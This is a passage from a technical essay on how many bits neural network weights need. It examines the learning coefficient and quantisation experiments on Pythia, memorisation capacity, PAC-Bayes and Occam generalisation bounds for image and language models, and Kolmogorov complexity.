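As with Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's boxes, specifying a setting within the tolerance takes −log₂ of the fraction of the agreed range that such settings fill. Each halving of ε then adds about λ bits. The following table gives the results for two weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth:

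| Loss | λ | m | Settings within the tolerance | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | A small disc | 20.3 |
| w₁² | ½ | 1 | A narrow strip | 10 |
| (w₁ + w₂)² | ½ | 1 | A narrow diagonal strip | 10 |
| w₁² · w₂² | ½ | 2 | A narrow cross | 7 |
| w₁⁴ | ¼ | 1 | A wider strip | 5 |

With a million examples, the (k/2)·log n formula gives about 20 bits in every row, because there are always two weights. Counting only the directions with curvature corrects the second and third rows, where one direction is flat. It fails for the last two rows because their losses have no curvature in any direction when both weights are zero. The formula then gives 0 bits, but the sender still needs 7 or 5.

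λ is d/2 if the data constrain all d weights, as in the first row, and smaller otherwise. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025) applies the same law to the neighbourhood of a single trained network, which gives that network its own λ, the local learning coefficient. Doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's changes the constant c but not λ, so the rescaling objection to flat minima does not apply to λ. The number of bits still depends on c.

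### A code that favours large volumes

In October 2025, Urdshals and colleagues used the volume law to build a two-part code for networks. It works as follows:

1. Sender and receiver choose a tolerance ε and agree on a finite list of distributions, so that everything the network can produce is within a KL divergence of ε from some entry.
2. They give each entry a probability roughly equal to the fraction of weight space that produces nearly the same distribution. An entry that fills a thousandth of the space takes about 10 bits, and one that fills a billionth takes about 30.
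3. The sender finds the entry closest to the best-fitting distribution, sends its codeword, and then encodes the data with that distribution.

The receiver gets a distribution rather than a particular set of weights. The volume includes every setting, anywhere in weight space, that gives nearly the same predictions, so the sender uses no bits to choose between orderings of the hidden units.

For n examples, the message exceeds the length of a code built for the true distribution by

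λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n nats,

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. The (k/2)·log n formula is the special case in which λ = k/2 and m = 1.

The proof uses a tolerance of a constant divided by n. The chosen entry is then within about 1/n of the true distribution, so it adds only a bounded number of nats to the code length of n examples. If the tolerance grows by a constant factor, the region around the chosen entry contains the original region around the true distribution, and vice versa. This growth changes the logarithm of the volume by only a constant, so the volume law also applies to the codeword's length. Substituting 1/n for ε gives the formula.

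A finer list of distributions would lengthen the codeword with no benefit, because even the best-fitting distribution is off by about 1/n when the data are a sample of size n. Making the tolerance g times larger shortens the codeword by about λ·log g nats, but the extra length of the encoded data can grow in proportion to g.

Different solutions in the same network can have different values of λ, so the solution that gives the shortest message can change as data accumulate. Suppose one solution has λ = 10 and another has λ = 100 but a loss 0.01 nats lower per example. Ignoring the bounded terms, the first gives the shorter message up to about 104,000 examples, and the second does after that. In singular learning theory, such a switch is called a phase transition. In a model where the loss curves in every direction around every solution, all solutions have λ = d/2, so the log n term can't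 cause a switch.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem requires that the network can produce the true distribution exactly and that the examples are independent. For language models, Urdshals and colleagues treat each block of text that fills the context window as one independent example. They consider this reasonable for how training loads text, though not for language itself. They also say the framework doesn't yet explain what models gain from later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

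The theorem also requires every possible outcome to have a probability above some fixed floor. The tested language models have a context window of 2,048 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so there are about 50,000^2,048 possible windows and the floor must be below one divided by that number. The constants in the proof grow as the floor shrinks. With a floor this low, the proof's upper and lower limits on the codeword's length are more than 40,000·λ nats apart, while the λ·log n term is only about 19·λ nats for the roughly 150 million windows of training text. The true length may be far closer to the formula than these limits suggest, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that for any realistic amount of text.

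### From volume to bits per weight

The code is a mathematical construction, and nobody could write out its list for a real network. To connect it with practical compression, Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument about quantisation, which means rounding the weights to a limited set of values. If every weight has the same step h, the weights that round to one grid point fill a small cell of volume about h^d. They assume that the loss stays within the tolerance as long as this cell is no larger than V(ε). Setting the two volumes equal gives

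bits per weight ≈ (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε).

But a cell can have the same volume as the low-loss region without fitting inside it. For the loss w₁² from the table, with two weights and λ = ½, the rule gives 5 bits per weight at a tolerance of 2⁻²⁰. Five bits allow 32 steps between −1 and 1, so rounding can move w₁ by up to 1/32 and raise the loss to 2⁻¹⁰, about a thousand times the tolerance. Meeting the tolerance takes 10 bits for w₁ and none for w₂. The rule's total of 10 bits is right, but a grid with equal steps gives both weights the same number of bits, so it has to use 10 for each.

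The rule therefore gives the average number of bits per weight that an ideal code would need. Rounding all the weights with the same step size can take many more bits, because the step must be small enough for the most sensitive directions.

### Rounding the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights. Pythia's developers released checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved throughout training. For each checkpoint, the researchers set any weight beyond a limit to that limit, then rounded all the weights to evenly spaced values that included zero. They searched for the limit that gave the lowest loss after rounding. Then they found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5, a threshold close to where the loss began to rise steeply.

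Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ needed more levels, and the relationship was nearly linear over a large part of training (R² of at least 0.98). Other tolerances gave similar curves. The linear fits were worse when the researchers set the limit at the largest weight instead of searching for it.

The analysis uses no checkpoints from after step 90,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, because the original training runs appeared to be unstable there. It also omits the step 90,000 checkpoints of two of the smallest models, because the rounding method failed on them. The straight-line fits also exclude some of the plotted checkpoints, so the R² describes only selected stretches of training.

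Other kinds of compression gave less clear results. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones mostly worked less well at higher λ, but the 6.9-billion-weight model levelled off late in training. Adding noise proportional to each weight mostly did more harm at higher λ, while adding noise of equal size to all weights gave a more complicated pattern. Removing attention heads (the parts of the model that combine information from different tokens) gave curves too jagged to compare.

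A tolerance of 0.5 nats (0.72 bits) per token is also far too loose to give the shortest message. By step 90,000, the models had trained on about 189 billion tokens, so the rounding would add around 136 billion bits to the description of that text, while all the weights of the largest model take only 110 billion bits at 16 bits each. The best rounding step for a single parameter adds half a nat to the description of the data. For 6.9 billion weights, this comes to at most 0.02 nats per token, so minimizing the total description length would require much finer rounding than the experiment used.

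### Levels or bits?

The rule predicts that the *logarithm* of the number of levels rises linearly with λ. Urdshals and colleagues report that the number of levels itself rises linearly, and say the rule predicts this. Elsewhere they describe the result as a linear relationship with compressibility "measured in bits". If the logarithm rises linearly, the number of levels rises exponentially, so the two descriptions can't both be exact.

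Over a limited range, a high R² doesn't distinguish a linear relationship from an exponential one. If the number of levels grows exponentially with λ, a straight line fits it with an R² of 0.98 when the number triples over the fitted checkpoints, and 0.99 when it doubles. The reported fits therefore don't contradict the rule, but they don't confirm the form of the relationship it predicts.

The size of the effect is harder to reconcile with the rule. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) equals 1, so the rule gives λ/d bits per weight. Even when the data constrain every weight, this is at most half a bit, which isn't enough for two levels. The estimates of λ were only in the hundreds. For the largest model, raising λ from 200 to 400 should add about 0.00000003 bits per weight, which no rounding experiment could detect. The volume law describes small tolerances, and at 0.5 the terms that the rule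 omits must account for nearly all of the bits.

The remaining evidence is a correlation, which training time could explain. In all but the smallest models, the estimated λ rose smoothly during training, and the researchers note that plotting the number of levels against the training step gives much the same curves. Any other quantity that rises steadily during training would also correlate with the number of levels. A stronger test would compare models that have different values of λ after the same amount of training.

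### Can anyone measure λ in a language model?

Nobody can calculate λ directly for a large transformer. Lau and colleagues estimate it by taking many random samples of the weights near the trained network, from a distribution that favours low loss. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network),

where nβ sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. If the volume shrinks as ε^λ, the average excess loss is λ/(nβ), so the multiplication recovers λ. The method gives accurate results for deep linear networks, which have no non-linear functions between their layers and for which theory supplies the true value. Lau and colleagues applied it to such networks with up to 100 million weights.

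For language models there is no known true value of λ to compare estimates with, and the estimates depend on the sampling settings. One setting controls how tightly the samples stay near the trained weights. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports repeated estimates of λ for the same model, with only the sampling changed. The estimate shifted steadily with the logarithm of that setting. Urdshals and colleagues say that the only theoretically justified value of β made their sampling unstable, so they used another. They regard estimates in the hundreds as unrealistic for models with millions or billions of weights, and rely on comparisons within one model at fixed settings.

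The samples may also be too far from the trained network. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that sampling the one-billion-weight Pythia model under standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, the data had almost no influence on where the samples fell.

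Ji and colleagues therefore measured the loss within a small region around the weights. They varied one of the model's 144 components at a time, each an attention head or a feed-forward block, while the model completed strings of nested brackets. In this region, the estimate is very nearly

½ Σ sμᵢ / (1 + sμᵢ),

where μᵢ is the curvature in direction i and s combines the two sampling settings. A direction with curvature well above 1/s counts as a half, and one well below it counts for almost nothing. If there were a clear gap between the steep directions and the flat ones, the sum would settle at a definite value as s increased. Ji and colleagues found no gap. A hundredfold increase in s, from 10⁴ to 10⁶, multiplied the estimate by about 16. The number of bits per weight that one would read off depends on where one stops.

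Singular learning theory differs from a count of curved directions on losses such as w₁²·w₂² and w₁⁴, but terms beyond the curvature made up only about 0.03 per cent of a typical estimate at s = 10⁴. This result comes from one model on one artificial task, and these terms contribute more when the sampling reaches further away.

A trained network is also rarely at an exact minimum, least of all halfway through training. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) calculates that on a straight slope the samples drift downhill, their average loss falls below that of the starting point, and the estimate becomes negative. Cai instead measures how much the loss varies between samples, which doesn't require knowing the minimum. On the same slope this gives a positive number, even though there is no curvature. The measured variation also includes noise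 from evaluating each sample on a random batch of examples. In small networks midway through training on handwritten digits, that noise made up 77.5 per cent of the variation.

The Pythia correlation may have a simpler explanation. The estimate of λ averages the rise in loss after random changes to all the weights, and rounding also changes all the weights slightly. For small changes, the rise in loss is proportional to the sum of the curvatures in both cases, so the λ estimate and the loss from rounding could increase together even if neither measured how the volume shrinks. Relating λ to rounding is still a useful check that the estimates reflect something real in the network.

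### Does more training use up the precision?

If more data justify more precise weights, rounding the weights should raise the loss more in models trained on more data. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) reports this result at every model size tested, for language models rounded after training. With the same amount of training text, rounding raised the loss less in larger models. The increase in loss grew exponentially as the number of bits fell.

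Its suggested explanation is that models compress more information into their weights as they see more data, so disturbing the weights destroys more of it. At some point, further training increases the damage from rounding by more than it improves the unrounded model. Training a model for longer can therefore make it worse once its weights are rounded to a few bits each.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) disputes the role of data. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, towards the end of training. In openly released language models, the damage from rounding rose abruptly when the learning rate fell, regardless of how much text the models had seen. According to the paper, the effect attributed to more data in earlier experiments was mostly due to the learning rate.

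Large training steps keep disturbing the weights, which plausibly stops the network from relying on their finer digits. Smaller steps let the network settle into a narrower region, where those digits matter. The weights can then need more precision at the end of training even if the model hasn't learned much more from its text. Pythia's learning rate also fell during training, while λ and the number of levels were changing.

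### How many bits can a weight memorise?

Another way to measure the information in the weights is to train a model on random data and count how many bits of it the model retains. Random data contain no patterns to generalise from, so the model can save bits on its training examples only by memorising them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-style transformers in *How much do language models memorize?*. As they enlarged the data set, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

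Other experiments give different figures. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found a capacity of about 2 bits per weight for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports random-label experiments with another family of transformers. A straight line fitted to the results for six model widths had a slope of 0.78 bits per weight, or 0.83 when forced through the origin.

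*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) covers adapters, small sets of new weights that developers add to an existing model and train while the original weights stay fixed. An adapter on a model with 1.5 billion weights stored 2.00 bits per adapter weight. This figure came from the largest data set tested, so the true capacity may be higher.

The adapter experiments also show how much the result depends on the method of counting. A random sequence counted as memorised only to the extent that its code length fell below 704 bits. For one smaller model, training on the largest data set reduced the code length of unseen random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840. The adapter had learned the general statistics of the random tokens, but no training sequence fell below 704 bits, so the measured memorisation was zero. Longer training might have changed this. Capacities measured this way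 are lower limits, because they include only what a particular training method stored in the time available.

### Stored, memorised and described bits

Bits per weight can refer to the description length, the size of the file (stored bits), or how much the network shortens the encoding of data that have no pattern (memorised bits).

A network's description length is at most the size of its file, as long as the code is at least as efficient as the file, because the file is one possible description. The counting argument for random labels gives the lower limit, since a network that saves M bits on random data almost always takes about M bits or more to describe.

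These limits can be far apart. An untrained network with a million random weights takes 16 million bits to store at 16 bits per weight. It has memorised nothing, and a sender who shares a random number generator with the receiver can describe it with a 64-bit seed. If the same network then memorises random data at 3.6 bits per weight, no code can describe it in fewer than about 3.6 million bits.

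Rounding that network to 3 bits per weight must therefore destroy at least 0.6 million of the bits it had memorised, however the levels are chosen. The same rounding can do less damage to a model trained on ordinary text, because that model doesn't have to fill its capacity with unrelated details. Morris and colleagues found that once the training data exceed a model's capacity, the model memorises less about individual examples and begins to generalise.

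A count of memorised examples leaves out the bits needed for general patterns. Qiu and colleagues' requential code encodes both, and used about one bit per weight for their language models. This is less than the 3.6 bits of memorised data that a weight can hold, and far less than the 16 bits that developers commonly use to store a weight.

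## Does a short code for the weights guarantee good predictions on new data?

If a network makes few errors on its training data and has a short enough description, a theorem called an Occam bound limits its error on new examples from the same source. The limit is calculated from the length of the description in bits. The theorem is named after the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable.

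### From bits to a limit on test error

Suppose first that someone picks a network before seeing any data. Its training error is the share of n random examples that it gets wrong, and its test error is the share it would get wrong in the long run. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, says how rarely luck makes the first much lower than the second. The probability that the test error exceeds the training error by t or more is at most

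e^(−2nt²).

This doesn't apply directly to a trained network, because training uses the data to set the weights and may produce a network whose training error is low by luck. The guarantee has to hold for every network that training could have produced. We therefore need the union bound, which is the rule that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate chances.

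Fix a prefix code for networks beforehand, and let K be the number of bits in a network's codeword. The proof in Wilson (2025), *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, divides an acceptable failure probability δ among the networks according to their prior probabilities. With this code, each network's share is δ·2^(−K). Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to that share and solving for t gives

t = √((K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

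By Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^(−K) add up to at most 1, so the shares add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the test error exceeds the training error by at most t, whichever network results from training.

A network with no training errors gets a stronger guarantee. If its test error is p, it gets n examples right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). Dividing δ in the same way limits the test error to (K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, the form that Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limits in percentage points are:

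| Description length, bits | Largest gap between test and training error | Largest test error with no training errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 26 | 14 |
| 100,000 | 83 | no limit |
| 32 million (a million 32-bit weights) | no limit | no limit |

For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, the bound on the gap between training error and error on new data reaches 100 percentage points when the code for the weights is about 144,000 bits long. A network that has memorised random labels for those pictures almost always needs at least about 166,000 bits, so the bound gives no guarantee for it.

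Testing is enough to find out how good a network is. A test of one finished network on 10,000 fresh examples limits the gap to 1.2 points at the same confidence, however many bits its weights take. An Occam bound instead uses only the training data and the description length, so it might help explain why trained networks predict well.

### The bits-back price in place of K

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace K with the KL divergence from posterior to prior. The prior P has to be fixed before the data are seen, but the posterior Q can be anything. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

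average test error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)),

where the divergence is in nats and both averages are over networks drawn from Q.

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) uses the bits-back argument to explain why the KL divergence is the right quantity. The PAC-Bayes theorem holds whether or not there is a second message, so the concern about subtracting the recovered bits doesn't apply here.

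The theorem bounds the average error of networks whose weights are drawn at random from Q. People normally use one fixed set of weights, such as the means of Q, and the theorem doesn't bound the error of that network.

### An informative bound for a noisy network

Researchers call a bound vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for modern networks with more weights than training examples. Their networks had 326,000 to 2.4 million weights and learned to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 using 55,000 MNIST images.

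Dziugaite and Roy first trained each network in the ordinary way. Then they gave every weight a Gaussian posterior and adjusted the means and variances to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. They point out that this is essentially the quantity Hinton and van Camp had minimised. They centred the prior on the network's random starting weights instead of zero, which is allowed because those weights don't depend on the data.

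For a network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 0.016 bits per weight. The noisy network misclassified 2.8 per cent of the training pictures and 3.4 per cent of the test pictures, and the bound on its test error was 16.1 per cent. Dziugaite and Roy used a sharper form of the theorem; the square-root formula would give about 24 per cent. The largest network had a bound of 22.3 per cent. When they trained a network on random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 nats and the bound was vacuous.

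The noisy network also compresses its training labels. Its weights take about 7,400 bits to describe and its errors take about 10,100 bits to correct, while the labels take 55,000 bits without the network.

### Compressed image networks

Lotfi and colleagues looked for short codes for exact weights. They let training move the weights only within a random subspace, as in the random subspace code that Blier and Ollivier tested, and rounded the coordinates to a few learned values. The description also included those values and the settings they had tried, such as the size of the subspace. One MNIST network took only 0.38 kB. The bounds on test error, at 95 per cent confidence, were:

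| Data set | Prior fixed before the data | Prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% |

For the last column, they trained a network in the ordinary way on part of the data and centred the prior on the result, so only the remaining examples count towards the bound. This is valid, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that it explains very little about how the network came to predict well. The divergence fell almost to zero, so the bound amounted to testing that network on held-out data.

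The bounds with a fixed prior did depend on structure in the data. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network, which is designed for images, had a better bound than a fully connected network with the same number of weights. Shuffling the pixels removed this advantage, and shuffling the labels raised every bound to 100 per cent.

### Language models

Language models raise two further problems. The theorems require a loss with an upper limit, but the number of bits needed to encode a token grows without limit as the probability the model assigns to it approaches zero. The theorems also assume independent examples, but the tokens in a text depend on one another.

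Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, mixed the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing, so that no token from a vocabulary of V tokens takes more than log₂(V/α) bits. They treated each document as one example because the tokens within a document are not independent. This left far fewer examples, so they had to compress the model severely. To do so, they trained a version of GPT-2 in a small random subspace from the start.

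Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted every token as an example. They used Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that allows each item in a sequence to depend on the earlier ones. With up to 1.2 trillion tokens, they could use published models and just round the weights:

| Model | Each example is | Bound, bits per token | Random guessing |
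|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, ordinary training | a document | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, trained in a subspace | a document | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, rounded | a token | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights, 2 bits each | a token | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights, 2 bits each | a token | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The larger of the two LLaMA models has a lower training loss but a worse bound. It takes about ten times as many bits to describe, which roughly triples the penalty.

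The token-level guarantee limits the expected loss on new next tokens drawn for the contexts in the training text, but it doesn't cover new contexts. The 2024 paper reports that an estimate of this loss had a 97.9 per cent correlation with accuracy on other tasks across several sizes of GPT-2. That is weak support, since larger versions of GPT-2 are better at nearly everything. A comparison with simple word statistics is more convincing. The best bound for a model that predicts each token from a table of the preceding ones was 10.5 bits, well above GPT-2's 7.6.

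### Rounding error inside the bound

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. If each weight takes b bits, the description length of the weights, spread over the training tokens, is

C = b·ln 2 / 20 nats per token,

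plus a negligible amount. They prove that the expected loss of the rounded and smoothed model exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + (the rise in training loss caused by rounding),

where Σ measures how far the losses on individual tokens stray from what the model itself expects. In the earlier token-level bound, the main penalty was proportional to √C. Here it is proportional to C, which is smaller when there are many tokens per weight.

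With 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, the four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.1, for a total of 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is around 2 nats per token, and random guessing gives a loss of about 11.

Using fewer bits per weight reduces the first three terms and increases the last, much as in a two-part code. But the precision that gives the strongest guarantee is much lower than the one that gives the shortest message. A fourth bit per weight shortens the message if it lowers the loss by more than 0.035 nats per token, but it improves this bound only if it lowers the loss by more than about 0.45 nats per token.

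Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia models with 4 bits per weight. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because its weights couldn't be rounded properly. For the others, both the bound and the training loss improved with size. The rounding error and Σ also fell. The two largest terms stayed the same because they depend only on the vocabulary, the number of bits per weight and the ratio of weights to tokens, so most of the guaranteed gap doesn't shrink as models grow.

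They also tried replacing the file size with the prequential regret, to get a description length that grows more slowly than the model. The regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights, but it would become smaller than the file size only at around 20 to 30 billion weights. This version is also less reliable, because the regret can fall below the network's true description length. A separate bound by Yang, Shi and colleagues, which also uses the regret, appears to allow any test error.

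### Do these bounds explain why networks generalise?

One objection is that the guarantees don't cover the networks people actually trained. The compressed GPT-2 of 2023 had a loss of 10.53 bits per token on new text and often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The ordinary GPT-2 had a loss of 4.35, but its bound was vacuous. So a long description doesn't imply bad predictions, and Lotfi and colleagues don't claim it does. Wilson replies that newer bounds cover models of practical use. This is fair for the rounded LLaMA models, which write good text, though their guarantee covers only contexts from the training data.

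Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many Generalization Measures for Deep Learning Are Fragile*, argue that a tight bound can still give the wrong explanation for generalisation. They recomputed the 2022 image bounds with different amounts of training data. The compressed networks had a large training error, which grew towards the test error as the data increased, while the divergence hardly changed. They conclude that the bounds are tight mainly because of this training error, and so reflect how well the network was compressed more than why the original network generalises.

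The constant divergence is less damaging than they suggest, because the bound divides it by the number of examples, so the penalty still shrinks as examples are added. Each of their curves also keeps the size of the subspace fixed, which leaves little room for the description length to change, whereas Lotfi and colleagues choose the size that gives the best bound. The large training error is a more serious problem. The theorem can explain why a compressed network with many training errors does about as badly on new data, but not why the original network, which fits its training data almost perfectly, does well.

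Zhang and Louis prefer a bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training labels. It correctly ranked two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 by difficulty. By contrast, a common PAC-Bayes measure computed from the trained weights gave nearly the same values for all three full data sets. But their bound doesn't account for how the network was trained, and they calculate it with an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide. They acknowledge that it can't show what a network gains by learning its own features.

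Wilson argues that older theory already allows for networks that can fit random labels and still predict well. Many researchers found such networks mysterious because classical measures of complexity depend on everything a class of models could fit. An Occam bound instead depends only on the training error and description length of the trained network. Wilson also argues that overparameterised networks are not special in this respect, and gives the example of a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on each coefficient that doubles from one degree to the next. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can also pass through every point of pure noise.

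Wilson also answers some common complaints about the Occam bound. It applies to ordinary networks without noise, because a computer stores each weight with a finite number of digits. The prior doesn't have to be realistic, since a poor prior only makes the bound looser.

Two of Wilson's other claims need qualifying. He cites the 16.6 per cent bound for CIFAR-10 as evidence that the bounds can be tight. That figure uses a prior trained on part of the data, an approach that the 2022 paper, which Wilson co-wrote, says explains little. With a fixed prior, the bound is 58.2 per cent. He also says that recent bounds can become tighter as models grow, but in the 2023 paper the bounds for five sizes of GPT-2 were between 11.95 and 12.12 bits, with no steady trend. For the rounded models of 2024, the bound rose from 7.61 bits at 124 million weights to 10.47 at 774 million.

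The bounds also don't explain why training finds compressible weights. Finzi and colleagues say that their argument from the training curve shows that a model's complexity is low but not why. Wilson says it is an open question why larger networks seem to favour compressible solutions. One idea is that flat regions take up a growing share of weight space as networks get larger, so training is more likely to end up in one. He cites experiments in support, in which researchers drew weights at random until they fitted the training data. The resulting networks predicted about as well as trained ones.

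All these guarantees also assume that new examples come from the same source as the training data. Yang, Li and colleagues compared two kinds of model that solve nested problems step by step. The first sees all the previous working, and the second sees only the current subproblem. Given enough data, the first matched the second on problems like those in training, but it failed on somewhat longer problems, where the second stayed accurate. An intermediate result may happen to equal the final answer throughout the training data, and copying it can take a shorter rule than solving the problem. A learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with the data would then learn to copy, and the Occam bound would still hold for problems like those it had trained on.

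## Is a network with a short weight code a simple function?

An Occam bound holds for any code for networks, as long as we choose the code before seeing the data. Two people can therefore choose different codes and disagree about which networks are simple. To call a function simple in itself, we need a measure that doesn't depend on the architecture or the prior, and the usual candidate is the length of the shortest computer program that computes the function.

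The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. The program can be in any language that can express every possible computation. By the invariance theorem, the choice of language changes the result by at most a constant. For any two such languages A and B,

K(f, in A) ≤ K(f, in B) + c,

where c is the length of an interpreter for B written in A. Putting this interpreter in front of a program written in B gives a program that runs in A. The constant depends on the two languages but not on f.

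The codeword for a network's weights becomes a program for the network's function f once we add a decoder and the software that runs the network. If the weights take L bits to describe, then K(f) ≤ L + c, where c covers the architecture, the prior and the software. A short weight code therefore implies a simple function, unless the architecture or the prior contains a lot of information.

A long weight code doesn't imply a complicated function. Suppose a network takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs "yes" if the number exceeds a threshold, which is its only weight. If all thresholds are equally likely beforehand, specifying the threshold to within an interval of width 2^(−1000) takes 1,000 bits, whether it is 1/√2 or a number picked by tossing coins. The coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than 1,000 bits, but a short program can calculate 1/√2 to 1,000 binary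 places, so the network with that threshold has a long weight code even though its function is easy to program.

Simplicity can also be measured by volume, as −log₂ of the fraction of weight space where the network computes the function. In the threshold network, this measure and the weight code both give 1,000 bits. In larger networks the volume measure can be much smaller, because it counts every region of weight space that gives the same function, while a weight code usually describes only one.

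### Any function is cheap in some language

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example of how simplicity depends on language. An unknown function maps the whole numbers from 0 to 18 to the same range, using arithmetic modulo 19 (only the remainder after dividing by 19 counts). It leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. The obvious guess is x, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits all three examples. For the input 0, x predicts 0 and the cubic predicts 9.

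In a language that describes polynomials by their coefficients, a straight line needs two coefficients, or 8.5 bits, and a cubic needs four, or 17 bits. If the language instead has a short form for formulas that begin with x³ − 4x², and none for straight lines, such a cubic takes 8.5 bits and a straight line takes 17. Similarly, a prior concentrated around the weights of one particular network lets that network be described in very few bits, however complicated its function. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that any prior can count as a preference for simplicity.

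One reply is that the language must be chosen before anyone sees the data. There are 361 straight lines in the example and 6,859 ways to label three inputs. If the labels were random, the chance that some line fits all three would be about 5 per cent. The chance would be the same for the 361 formulas that begin with x³ − 4x², if somebody had picked that form beforehand. But Ebtekar and colleagues picked it to fit the three examples, so the fit is not evidence for it. An unusual language is therefore legitimate if it was chosen before the data were seen, although this is hard to establish for most neural architectures.

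Another reply is that the constant matters less as data accumulate. If an interpreter takes 10,000 bits, the lengths of a function's shortest descriptions in two languages can differ by that much. That difference is negligible when spread over a trillion training tokens, but it is far larger than the roughly 200 bits needed to encode the labels of 60 digit pictures. The invariance theorem also covers only languages that can express every computation. The threshold network's weight code isn't one of these, and the difference in length between it and the program for 1/√2 grows without limit as the required precision increases.

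Finally, successful architectures may suit real-world data, as Lotfi and colleagues' bounds for convolutional networks suggest for photographs. But past success can't justify a description language without further assumptions. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that predicting which kind of problem comes next is itself a prediction problem, and any kind of problem could logically come next.

They propose replacing absolute simplicity with accessibility, meaning the length of the shortest program that has access to everything the learner already knows. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but somebody who owns a copy can point to it in a few words. They prove that, up to a constant, the loss of an ideal learner with this preference exceeds a rival predictor's loss by at most the extra information about the data in the rival's code. This explains why it can be sensible to use an established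 architecture without counting its bits. However, accessibility is not a property of the function alone, and nobody can compute the ideal learner's predictions.

### Weight codes that approach program length

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* examines whether a code for transformer weights can have the same guarantee as program length. The researchers call a two-part code universal if its shortest message is at most a constant longer than any other two-part code's, whatever the data. This requires that the network can compute every computable function and that, for each function f, the prior gives some set of weights computing f a codeword at most a constant longer than K(f).

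A single transformer can't meet the first requirement, because it has a fixed number of layers and a limited context. The researchers therefore use a family of transformers of increasing size. They store the program in a series of learned tokens placed before the input, and set the remaining weights to act as an interpreter. Tokens that the program doesn't use can keep the prior as their posterior, so they add no bits. The description length is the length of the program plus a constant for the interpreter. All the layers share weights, because a program that runs for longer needs more layers, and giving each layer its own weights would lengthen the description.

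They also worked out how close some practical methods come to this ideal. A method that rounds the token values, shares weights between layers and chooses how many program tokens to use gives a bound equal to the program's length plus log₂ of the maximum length. If the number of tokens is fixed at the maximum, the bound grows with that maximum instead of the program's actual length. Storing the program in ordinary feedforward weights is also inefficient, because the number of weights in their construction grows with the square of the program's length.

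These guarantees apply to the shortest message, which training may not find. In the test on strings of 0s and 1s, training never came close to the short hand-built solution. Counting the bits for the weights raised accuracy on longer strings only from 56.4 to 60.4 per cent.

### Does weight-space volume measure program length?

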